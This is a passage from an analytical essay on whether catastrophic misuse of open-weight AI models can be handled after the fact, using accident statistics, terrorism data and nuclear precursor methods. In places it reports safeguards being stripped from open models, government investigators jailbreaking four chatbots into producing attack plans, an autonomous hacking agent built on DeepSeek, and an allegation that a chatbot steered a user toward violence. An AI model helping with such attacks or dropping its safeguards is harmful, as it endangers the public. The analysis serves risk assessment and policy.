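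Law after the fact also suits nudification because lawmakers can learn from many cases. American states began passing laws against "revenge porn" in the early 2010s, and 48 had some law on intimate image abuse by 2023. Congress then made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime, including when the images are AI-made. The Grok episode exposed gaps in EU law and prompted the ban on nudification tools. American victims still lack a federal right to sue over such fakes, which the DEFIANCE Act would create (NCOSE, *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*, 2026). Lawmakers could keep revising these laws because each case, though terrible for the victim, left society able to respond.

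Refining the law case by case would be an unacceptable way to learn about mass-casualty attacks. If a legal system needed 20 cases to get its rules right, and each case killed 10,000 people, 200,000 people would die in the process. The attacks might also come decades apart, so each new law would have to deal with different technology from the last one. Lawmakers can learn something from foiled plots and smaller attacks, but they would still have far fewer cases than they have had with fake nudes.

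### The case for resilience

Advocates of open release can best reply that downstream measures include much more than punishing people afterwards. An attacker still needs materials or vulnerable targets, whatever a model tells him. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether an order matches a known pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Governments can restrict dangerous materials, software companies can patch vulnerabilities, and hospitals can keep backups. These measures can prevent or limit harm whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or a library.

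Existing laws already allow prosecution before anyone has died. The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to develop or acquire a biological agent for use as a weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it a crime to prepare an act of terrorism, with the same maximum. Police can therefore arrest someone who is assembling a laboratory for an attack, even if they haven't made anything yet.

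Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument for this approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think safeguards inside a model are a weak defence because the model lacks context. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a fraudster, and the text may be identical. The email provider has more context, since it can see who is sending the message and to how many people.

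They contrast resilience, which means preparing society to prevent and absorb harm from any source, with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful models in a few hands. They expect nonproliferation to be very hard to enforce as models become cheaper to train. It is also brittle, because a single leak or foreign release could defeat it and expose a society that had neglected its other defences. This is a serious objection to any policy that only restricts weights, particularly since Chinese companies now publish some of the best open models.

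The essay also assumes that AI will spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes this in its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that people have taken up AI remarkably quickly. Amodei raises a more specific objection, warning that defences against a pandemic virus could take years to build. If he is right, resilience is a good goal but not a reason to release a dangerous model before the defences exist.

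Resilience also has to improve as attackers become more capable. As an invented example, suppose that without open models one competent group per decade would attempt a mass-casualty attack, and defences would stop 80% of attempts. That gives an expected 0.2 successful attacks per decade. If open models raised the number of competent attempts to five, the same defences would let through one attack per decade on average, and they would have to stop 96% of attempts to keep the number at 0.2. Anyone who proposes relying on resilience therefore needs some reason to think that defences will improve about as much as the threat.

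Laws against preparation also work only if somebody notices the preparation. The Georgia investigation began when a student told a school officer that Richardson had asked her for pictures. In Ohio, local police learned of Strahler's conduct before the FBI took over. Both men had victims who could come forward, but a person planning a biological attack has none until he carries it out. The police would depend on surveillance, worried relatives or suppliers who became suspicious. A company that runs a closed model could also notice alarming requests, but it would not see requests to an open model that someone runs at home.

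On balance, the resilience argument is much stronger than the argument from nudification, but it is a different argument. DNA screening and laws against preparation would be just as useful if nudification had never happened, and the response to nudification provides no evidence about how well they work. Advocates who rely on them are no longer claiming that society can wait for a catastrophe and deal with it afterwards. They also have to show that the defences are good enough now, even though many of them depend on companies and hospitals doing tedious work properly.

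### Which parts of the response carry over

The most useful part of the response to nudification is probably the pressure on intermediaries. MrDeepfakes survived for about seven years, then closed when one company stopped serving it. An attacker might similarly depend on DNA suppliers and cloud companies. Experience with fake nudes also suggests that people who lose one provider look for another, so a check is much less useful if some suppliers ignore it. Cooperation between Italian, American and French police is another good precedent, since a plot might also cross several borders.

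The EU's rule about modified models now applies to systems that make intimate images or child abuse material, but a legislature could also make people liable for publishing a text model after removing its safeguards against helping with weapons. This liability would apply before an attack, and many of the people it targets are hobbyists and companies that a fine would deter. They could still publish models without dangerous capabilities.

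Removal orders and damages would not work for catastrophic misuse. Taking down a fake nude within 48 hours can spare the victim a great deal, because much of the harm comes from other people seeing it, but a court has no similar way to stop an epidemic. Imprisoning an attacker who survived would not undo the attack, though it would prevent him from carrying out another.

Partial success also helps less against catastrophic misuse. If the law drove nine in ten nudification sites out of business and their customers gave up, many women and girls would be better off. Removing nine in ten copies of a dangerous model would do much less, because a determined attacker needs only one. Removal would still stop some careless or impatient people.

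## What years without a catastrophe can show

Some defenders of open release point out that people have been downloading powerful open-weight models for years and no catastrophe has followed. Lambert makes a cautious version of this point in Interconnects, recalling that earlier waves of alarm about language models "came and went". He doesn't conclude that later models will be safe, and he considers the cyber risk from a model like Mythos far more tangible than the earlier worries. A bolder advocate would say that these years without a catastrophe show that the danger is tiny.

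### What has and hasn't happened

The claim that open models have not yet caused a catastrophe needs careful wording, because people have already used them in real attacks. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* cites the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI. The increase may have other causes too. DeepSeek's open models are popular with these hackers. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits security holes, and another used what was probably DeepSeek to attack a Taiwanese company's email system. None of the attacks described did damage on a national scale.

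There is less evidence of terrorist use. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested more than 130 models and reported in October 2026 that it had found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using them, apart from one chatbot (CBS News, *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, a self-described Nazi made the chatbot by giving a persona to a model without safeguards, then sold it for $14.88, a number neo-Nazis use as a symbol.

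NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reported that two American attackers used AI in 2025. A soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas had consulted ChatGPT, a closed system. A man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four others, had asked a chat program about explosives. Officials did not name that program.

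As of December 2026, no public report seems to tie an open-weight model to a mass-casualty attack or to a cyberattack that did damage on a national scale. This premise is narrower and more accurate than "nothing has happened".

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has not yet killed anyone. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published a rule of thumb for such cases in 1983, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). If none of *n* patients suffered the event, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*.

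The derivation is short. If the event has probability *p* for each patient, and the patients are independent, the probability that none of them suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* would make a clean record very unlikely. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

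Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

If an event can happen at any time, at a constant yearly rate *r*, the probability of no events in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/*T*. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, 4.3 years before December 2026, so the upper bound is 3/4.3, or about 0.7 catastrophes a year.

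That bound is equal to seven catastrophes per decade, and hardly anybody in the debate expects a rate near it. If the true rate were 10% a year, there would be a 65% chance of getting through 4.3 years without a catastrophe, and at 1% a year the chance would be 96%. It would take 30 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 10% a year, and 300 to bring it down to 1%.

Treating 0.7 as an estimate of the danger would be just as wrong. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*) as a best estimate when nothing has happened yet. Using 4.3 years for *n* gives about 9% a year. But the formula uses only the length of the record, so it would give the same 9% for an asteroid hitting London. They proposed it for comparing medical procedures with dozens or hundreds of patients, and it isn't much use with so few years.

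### Updating an existing forecast

Most people already have some opinion about the danger, and the quiet years should change it by a definite amount. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that open models lead to catastrophes at a rate of 10% a year or 0.1% a year. The quiet period had a probability of 65% at the higher rate and 99.6% at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate is now

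0.65 / (0.65 + 0.996) = 0.395

or about 40%, down from 50%. Her average forecast falls from about 5% a year to 4%. This is a real improvement, though a modest one, and it would take about 30 quiet years to bring the probability of the higher rate down to 5%.

People who disagreed before will mostly still disagree. An optimist who gave the higher rate a 10% chance should now give it 7%, and a pessimist who gave it 90% should give it 85%.

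This dependence on the starting opinion is a general problem with events that have never happened. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reworks an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which none of 167 patients given a new X-ray contrast agent has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients, and a doctor who expects the new one to be roughly similar gets an upper bound of 0.11% from the same data, about a sixteenth as high. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state their starting opinions openly, because supposedly neutral ones also give very different answers when the count is zero. Open models have no comparable predecessor with a long record, so the choice of starting opinion is even harder to defend.

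### Which years count

Both calculations assume that the world was exposed to the risk for all 4.3 years. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument from quiet years. Quigley and colleagues describe *n* as the number of "opportunities or exposures to the risk", but the 4.3 years start with Stable Diffusion, an image model that can't explain how to grow a pathogen.

Critics of open release mostly worry about models above some level of ability. If no open model had reached that level in 2023, the year would have passed without a catastrophe whether the critics were right or wrong. The likelihood ratio for such a year is 1, so it should not change the forecast.

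The starting date therefore determines the result. The last column below starts from the same even odds that the rate is 10% or 0.1% a year.

| The count starts with | Quiet years to December 2026 | Upper bound on the yearly rate | Probability of the 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 40% |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 47% |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 0.5 | 6 | 49% |
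| A model that nobody has released yet | 0 | None | 50% |

For biology, August 2025 may be too early to start counting years without a catastrophe. OpenAI released gpt-oss that month and judged that even a modified version would not give novices meaningful help. The release of Kimi K3 is a more plausible start. Kimi K3 is close to the best American models in general ability, but that doesn't prove it could help with a mass-casualty attack, so the right count could still be zero years.

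The half-year may also be too generous because few attackers may be able to afford to run a dangerous model. The researchers NDTV quoted in late summer had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Lambert roughly estimates that running an open model on the scale of Mythos would take about a hundred high-end Nvidia chips, at around $10,000 a day. If very few would-be attackers can run a dangerous model, a year without a catastrophe is only a partial test of the danger. Safeguards delay attackers much less, because versions of popular open models with refusals removed appear online less than three days after release, according to Tech Against Terrorism.

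A year when the risk was lower can count as a fraction of a year. If the annual risk in the 3.8 years before Kimi K3 was a tenth of the present risk, those years would add the equivalent of 0.38 years to the half-year since. The forecaster would then end at 48%.

An advocate can fairly complain that this lets critics explain away any number of quiet years by saying that the models weren't good enough yet and restarting the count at the next release. The remedy is to decide in advance how capable a model must be, based on a test of what people can do with an unguarded model, and to start the count when an open model reaches that level. Amodei argued in his July statement for Anthropic that the risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". The tests he wants would also establish when the count starts, and critics would then have to accept later quiet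 years as evidence against their view. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark can't be used for this because it measures whether a model provides what someone asked for, not whether anyone could act on it.

### Counting users, models or attempts

Another reply is that we should count users instead of years. Four years is a short time, but millions of people have used open models in that time, and none of them has caused a catastrophe. If the number is 10 million, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the chance that a given user causes one, which sounds very safe.

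Expressing the bound per user doesn't lower the yearly bound. Ten million users in 4.3 years is about 2.3 million a year, and multiplying this by 3 catastrophes per 10 million users gives the original bound of 0.7 catastrophes a year. Any other number of past users would give the same result, because the number cancels out. If twice as many people use open models next year, the bound for that year doubles to 1.4. Nearly all these users have no wish to kill anybody, so their good behaviour isn't evidence about those who do.

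Counting models has the same problem. CBS News reported that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The rule requires independent trials, but many of these are variants of the same few models, available to the same people. Treating each as a separate trial would therefore make the risk per model look tiny without justification. An attacker would presumably choose the most capable model, so thousands of weak variants add almost no evidence about the risk.

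Attempts would be the most informative unit to count, because they would show how often people who try to do serious harm with an open model succeed. But it is hard to decide what counts as an attempt. For example, Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes how a hacker gave instructions to an AI agent, which used DeepSeek to look for targets, download attack code and run it without further help. All of the agent's autonomous attacks failed.

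In one session the agent found 84 servers running a program with a known security hole, but only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because the server lacked a necessary setting. A single failure is compatible with any success rate up to 95%. Counting all 84 servers as failures would wrongly lower that upper bound to 3.6%.

The same hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three. If the agent had been as good as he was, it would still have had about an even chance of breaking into none of its first hundred targets. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that it was worse than a human, unless it attacked several hundred systems.

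Researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found this operation only because the agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the hacker's files. Outsiders may never learn of failed attempts by more careful people. Only developers of closed models have some idea of how often people try, because they have usage data, which already shows attempts at cyber and biological misuse, according to The Decoder's report on Amodei's statement. A failed attempt to grow a pathogen with an open model's help might leave only a ruined culture. If the police foil a plot, they may not find out which model the plotters used or, as in Palm Springs, may not make it public.

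Successful attacks are much easier to count, at least in biology. Nobody would overlook a biological attack with mass casualties, and none has happened since 2022, with or without AI. This count therefore doesn't depend on whether investigators could identify the model used. Identifying the model matters more for cyberattacks, because serious ones are common and researchers can't always tell which model the attackers used.

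Failed attempts that nobody detected would show that attacks with open models are harder than they look, but also that more people are trying them than is known. They would not change the number of years without a catastrophe, so the upper bound on the yearly rate of catastrophes would stay the same.

A past without catastrophe might mislead us, but only about events that leave no observers, such as extinction, because nobody would be alive to look back on them. This observer-selection effect doesn't apply to an attack that killed ten million people, which would leave billions to record it.

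### Claims about earlier models

The years without a catastrophe are good evidence against very high rates. If open models had led to an average of one catastrophe a year since August 2022, the chance of seeing none by now would be 1.4%. Anyone who believed that releasing the weights of any capable model would soon lead to disaster should have changed their mind.

Years without a catastrophe can also test claims that a particular generation of models was already dangerous, because those claims specify which years count. In 2023 the think tank RAND had experts plan hypothetical biological attacks with the help of chatbots whose safeguards they had bypassed. Dark Reading's *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack* quotes the study's warning that existing AI might quickly close the knowledge gaps that had defeated earlier attackers. RAND's example was Aum Shinrikyo, a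 Japanese doomsday cult that failed to make a weapon from botulinum toxin.

About three years have passed since then. If the warning meant that such an attack would now happen about once a year, the chance of three years without one would be 5%, and we could reject the warning fairly confidently. If it meant that the risk had risen to 5% a year, the chance would be 86%, and three years without an attack would be only weak evidence against it. RAND wrote only that AI "may" have this capability, which is closer to the second reading. The absence of a catastrophe refutes only the boldest forecasts, though forecasts about named models have often failed in ways that are easier to check.

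The absence of an attack also doesn't show why none happened. The chatbots of 2023 may have given poor advice, or they may have given good advice that nobody who wanted to kill thousands of people had the laboratory to use. A critic who says an early model contained hazardous knowledge could therefore be right even though no attack followed.

Years without a catastrophe are most useful for decisions about releasing models no more capable than those already available for several years. Would-be attackers have had time to try the existing models, so releasing another like them is unlikely to cause a sudden run of attacks. If an open model is the first to give novices real help with a pathogen, only the years after its release count as evidence about the risk from that help.

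## Whether many small harms predict a large one

Small harms help predict a disaster only when they have enough in common with it. Most people expect a disaster to be more likely where small things keep going wrong, and researchers have studied this idea in mines, building sites, terrorist attacks and nuclear power stations. There has been no catastrophe from open models since 2022, but there have been many smaller harms, and a critic of open release could take these as a sign of what is coming.

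### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that shaped workplace safety for most of the next century. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. In the 1960s Frank Bird added that minor and major accidents have similar causes, and that how badly someone gets hurt is a matter of luck. If so, a company could prevent deaths by preventing minor accidents.

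Later figures don't fit a fixed ratio, under which minor and serious harms would fall at the same rate. In American construction, the rate of non-fatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024). *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals, also reports that serious injuries and deaths fell much more slowly than minor injuries over a decade.

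One reason is that the same minor injury can come from a dangerous event or a harmless one. Krause, a safety specialist, gave The Safety Mag the example of two workers with the same bruise, one from falling off a railcar and the other from bumping into someone in a hallway. The injuries look identical in the company's statistics, but preventing hallway collisions won't save lives.

Data from American mines show how much the causes of injuries and deaths can differ. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, studied 27,466 mines between 2000 and 2012. Handling materials caused 34% of the injuries that led to lost or restricted working days. It was not among the ten most common causes of death, and the tenth accounted for 1.3% of deaths. Preventing every accident from handling materials would therefore have cut these injuries by about a third and deaths by at most 1.3%.

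In the construction study, a panel of safety experts read descriptions of 38 accidents without knowing how badly anyone had been hurt, and looked for seven possible causes. Direct controls, meaning physical protections that work even if someone makes a mistake, were missing in all 13 serious accidents but only one of the 13 minor ones. The workers had no adequate work plan or had not followed one in 92% of the serious accidents and 23% of the minor ones. Human factors such as complacency about risk did not differ significantly between the two groups.

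The researchers also found that 12 near misses with the potential to kill had much the same causes as the serious accidents. This result follows partly from their definition of such a near miss, which required a direct control to be missing. They also counted an injury as minor only if it involved little physical energy, which would exclude the man who fell off the railcar. Still, the study supports the sensible conclusion that a company trying to prevent deaths should focus most on accidents that could have killed someone.

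Heinrich was partly right, though. Moore and colleagues found that for each permanently disabling injury at a mine, a death there the following year was 6.6 times as likely. Much of this was because mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked, the factor fell to 1.37. Each near miss still raised the probability of a death by 2%, but less severe injuries no longer had a significant effect. Accident records can therefore help identify the mines where people are most likely to die, even if preventing the most common accidents would save few lives.

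### Heavy tails and terrorist attacks

Statisticians can also use small events to estimate how often much larger ones happen. The estimate depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Adult height has a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but deaths per terrorist attack have a heavy tail. Most deadly attacks kill a few people, a small number kill hundreds, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest.

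Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Of these, 994 killed at least ten people. Above that size, the data fit a power law with a density exponent of 2.4, which means that the probability density for *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^(−2.4). The probability of an attack with *at least* *x* deaths is the sum over all larger sizes, and its exponent is smaller by one:

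P(at least *x* deaths, given at least 10) = (*x*/10)^(−1.4)

Attacks at least ten times larger are therefore about 25 times rarer (10^1.4), and those at least a hundred times larger are about 630 times rarer (100^1.4). From 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, we would expect about 40 with at least 100 deaths and 1.6 with at least 1,000. The database records 2,749 deaths in New York on 11 September. The expected number of attacks at least that large is 0.38, so the chance of one or more is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

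This calculation assumes that the power law is correct and that its exponent is known exactly. Clauset and Woodard's main method relaxes both assumptions. They removed the 11 September attack and drew a new sample of the same size at random from the rest, allowing repeats. They then fitted a curve to the largest attacks in the sample and used it to calculate the chance of an attack as large as the one they removed. They did this 10,000 times for each type of curve and averaged the results.

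| Curve fitted to the largest attacks | Chance of at least one attack that size, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with its starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The data don't show which of the three types of curve is right, so the overall estimate is 11–35%. A second database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with an interval of 12–85%. Both ranges are wide, but they support Clauset and Woodard's conclusion that an attack of that size was not a statistical fluke.

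Clauset and Woodard's method treats every attack as an independent draw from a distribution that never changes, though they say it would be foolish to believe this in a very strong sense. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) criticizes relying on past events alone to predict rare ones. Clauset and Woodard's reply, *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), points to how regular the worldwide pattern is and suggests that much smaller attacks can yield accurate estimates for large ones. Their work is probably the best precedent for predicting a large deliberate harm from small ones.

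Even so, the curve is unreliable far beyond the data. Extended to attacks that kill ten million people, the power law gives a chance of about four in a million over 40 years. This low figure isn't reassuring, because such an attack would be more than 3,000 times deadlier than the largest in the database, and a virus, unlike a truck bomb, spreads from person to person. When Clauset and Woodard separated the attacks by weapon, they estimated the historical chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 11 September at 2.3%, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. Chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare, so there is little data to fit a curve to.

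### Why counts of fake nudes don't fit

To apply this method to nudification, an analyst would need a list of incidents and the size of each. If size is measured in deaths, nearly every incident has a size of zero, below the ten deaths at which the curve starts. Ten times as many fake nudes would not change the set of 994 attacks or the estimate based on it.

The analyst could count victims instead. Ronald Richardson, the Georgia man sentenced in September 2026, had more than 150, and researchers identified 3,803 people in the videos on MrDeepFakes. With enough such figures, the analyst could estimate the chance that a single offender or website will have 100,000 victims. That estimate would be useful, but only for forecasting more fake nudes, because no incident on the list would grow into an epidemic or a power cut, however many people it harmed.

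Totals such as 40 million monthly visitors are even less suitable for predicting a large harm. The harm from nudification adds up victim by victim, through many people's separate decisions. If a million incidents have one victim each, the largest still has only one. The estimate for terrorism depends on the size of single attacks, which a total of many small incidents doesn't measure.

Heinrich's triangle is no more useful here. It was based on workplace accidents, and even among those, minor and fatal injuries often have different causes. Nudification and biological attacks have even less in common, so the ratio of one to the other would mostly reflect how many people want each outcome. It could change tenfold because fake nudes had become cheaper to make.

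### How nuclear engineers count near misses

Nuclear engineers also need to estimate the risk of a disaster that almost never happens, serious damage to a reactor's core. They do this by studying precursors, smaller events that went through some of the steps that lead to core damage. A review committee recommended this approach to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1978, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme the following summer, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme's first report covered about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors, according to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004).

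Whether an event qualifies depends on the conditional probability that it would have led to core damage. Analysts take what went wrong as given, then estimate how likely each of the remaining safety systems was to fail. Suppose a plant lost its outside power supply. If there was a 1 in 500 chance that the backup generators would all fail and, if they did, a 1 in 20 chance that the operators could not restore power in time, the conditional probability of core damage was 1 in 10,000.

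NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the basic threshold for a precursor at one in a million, though it can be higher for some events. An event at one in 10,000 or above, like the invented power failure, is an "important" precursor, and one at one in 1,000 or above is "significant". The programme also covers degraded conditions, such as a generator that was broken but wasn't needed during that time. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

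Most reported problems don't qualify as accident precursors. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 event reports for 2024. Staff selected 24 for analysis and found nine precursors, and an inspection added a tenth. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. The average risk from those two was about 67 times the average from the other 72, so even a count of genuine precursors is a poor measure of the danger.

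The programme also left out a security failing at the Millstone power station in 2024. Inspectors had rated the failing as more than minor, but it did not increase the risk of core damage. Similarly, fake nudes are a serious problem, but they are not part of the sequence of events that leads to a pandemic.

### Which cases of misuse qualify

To apply the NRC's test to open models, an analyst would assume that an event has happened and estimate the probability that the remaining steps to a catastrophe would follow. Making a fake nude completes none of the steps to a mass-casualty attack and makes none of them more likely, so even a hundred thousand such images do not raise the probability of an attack.

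Removing the refusals from a text model is closer to a degraded condition, in which a safeguard is out of service but no attack has begun. The added risk depends on what the model can do. It would be small for gpt-oss, which OpenAI judged unable to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. For a model that could give such help, the risk might be large, and it would last as long as people kept copies.

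Foiled plots can be strong precursors, depending on how far the plotters got. Suppose police arrest a group that has used an open model to produce a small amount of a dangerous pathogen. The analyst should treat the arrest as a safety system that worked but could have failed. If the police had an even chance of missing the group, and the group then had a 10% chance of producing enough of the pathogen, a 20% chance of spreading it effectively and a 30% chance of overcoming public health defences, the conditional probability of catastrophe was 0.3%. The NRC would call a nuclear event at that level significant. A group that had only discussed the idea might fall below the threshold for a precursor. A plot that made no use of AI would be a precursor of biological terrorism, but not of catastrophic misuse of a model.

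Failed attacks should be judged the same way. The hacker whose DeepSeek agent attacked servers in 2026 had an open model, a target and working attack code, but the break-in failed because one server setting was missing. The attempt was clearly a precursor of a break-in, but it would be a precursor of national-scale damage only if access to that server could have led to something like a power grid, which is unlikely for an arbitrary server on the internet.

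The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Florida, Nevada and Finland, in which lone extremists consulted chatbots before attacks. These people were willing to attack, which is the rarest requirement for an attack. Their cases are plausible precursors of a deadlier attack of the same kind, but they provide little evidence about the risk of biological weapons unless an attacker was also trying to make one.

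The same article describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas. The suit alleges that Google's closed chatbot Gemini sent him to Miami International Airport in 2025 to destroy a truck, and that the only reason he did not act was that no truck appeared. Google says the conversations were part of a lengthy role-play. If the allegation is true, this was a near miss in which a chatbot led a deluded man towards violence, not a case of deliberate misuse.

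Tests can reveal precursors too. The NRC's provisional list of precursors for 2024 includes a generator that failed during a routine test, because it would also have failed in an emergency. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office found a similar fault in four closed AI systems. They bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained attack plans in under 12 hours, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. A bomb squad commander confirmed that one of the bombs would detonate. How much this fault adds to the risk depends on how much better the plans were than what a bomber could find elsewhere.

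Suspicious questions are the hardest cases. Mediafax's *WSJ*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes ChatGPT users who asked how to make pathogens airborne or how to alter the measles virus to resist the vaccine. It was unclear whether they were trying to make weapons or testing the chatbot. A question from someone with no laboratory adds almost nothing to the risk, but the same question from a trained virologist with a grudge could be a serious precursor to an attack. Small probabilities can also add up. If a thousand people each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about one in a thousand.

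A precursor programme for AI would need far better reporting. American nuclear plants are legally required to report failures of their safety functions, and the NRC keeps inspectors on site, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". OpenAI banned the accounts in the Wall Street Journal's investigation but did not alert the authorities, and Mediafax notes that no federal rule required it to. If someone ran an open model at home, there would be no company to report misuse.

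### When careless release is the common cause

Critics of open release could draw a better argument from the mine study. Accidents at a mine helped predict deaths at the same mine, perhaps because poor management contributed to both. If developers are as careless with text models as with image models, abuse of their image models could also help predict a catastrophe involving their text models, even if the abuse did not contribute to it.

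The nuclear record makes this more plausible. Hunter examines precursors in which an inspection finding significantly affected risk, and links them mostly to inadequate procedures and ineffective programmes for correcting known problems. Either failing could affect several safety systems at once. The construction study also found that poor planning was much more common before serious accidents than before minor ones, although it did not show that poor planning was the cause.

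There is a little evidence of such consistency among AI developers. OpenAI filtered the training data of DALL-E 2 in 2022, and in 2025 it was the only one of ten developers whose technical report described testing a language model after tampering. But two examples from one company are weak evidence. None of the other nine reported such tests, so this measure can't show whether those that were more careful with image models were also more careful with language models.

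A proper test would resemble the mine study. Researchers would list the developers that have released both image and text models, and measure how often people abused each developer's image models. They would adjust for downloads, as Moore and colleagues adjusted for hours worked, because popular models attract more of every kind of use. They would then check whether the developers with the worst records went on to release text models with less filtering and testing than their competitors. The evidence would be stronger if developers that tightened their image releases after a scandal also became more careful with text, or if internal documents showed the same managers overruling safety staff in both cases.

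Regulators could use a positive result to decide which developers to inspect first. It would also justify a higher estimate of the probability that safeguards fail, which is one of the steps towards a catastrophe. But it would not show how much a bad record with image models raises the probability of a catastrophe itself. Moore and colleagues could estimate their factor of 1.37 because they had 668 fatal accidents to compare with the earlier injuries, whereas there have been no catastrophes from open models so far.

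## Whether a smaller attack would come first

Someone can accept that fake nudes and other small harms predict little about a catastrophe and still think governments can wait. They might argue that a fairly bad attack with an open model will probably come before a terrible one and will frighten governments into acting. Such an attack would be a warning event if the public could see it and there was still time to prevent something worse.

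### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander made this argument in August 2026 in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He doubts that open release can last but is neutral about it for now. He advises AI safety campaigners against fighting for a ban, because he thinks they would use up their influence and still lose.

He writes that the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, and gives 9/11 and Covid as examples. He therefore thinks campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. That includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. It doesn't include criminals using open models to hack people, who might do billions of dollars of damage, because he expects governments to ban open weights long before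 the internet collapses.

Alexander worries more about bioterrorism, though he takes comfort from the incompetence of most bioterrorists. The median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up to mass killing. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of trouble might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything".

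He grants one serious counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

Much of this argument is about how campaigners should use their limited influence. A government that can require testing at modest cost isn't in their position, so it would need a separate reason to wait.

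### The chance of a warning

The counterargument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose people make serious attempts at biological attacks at an average rate of *r* a year, independently of each other, and *T* years pass between modest and extreme uplift, meaning the help that AI gives an attacker. The chance of at least one attempt in that time is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

An attempt is a warning only if investigators notice it and trace it to AI. If they do this for a fraction *q* of attempts, the rate of recognised attempts is *qr*, and the formula becomes 1 − e^(−*qrT*). The last column below uses *q* = 0.5.

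| Serious attempts a year (*r*) | Years between modest and extreme uplift (*T*) | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of a recognised attempt |
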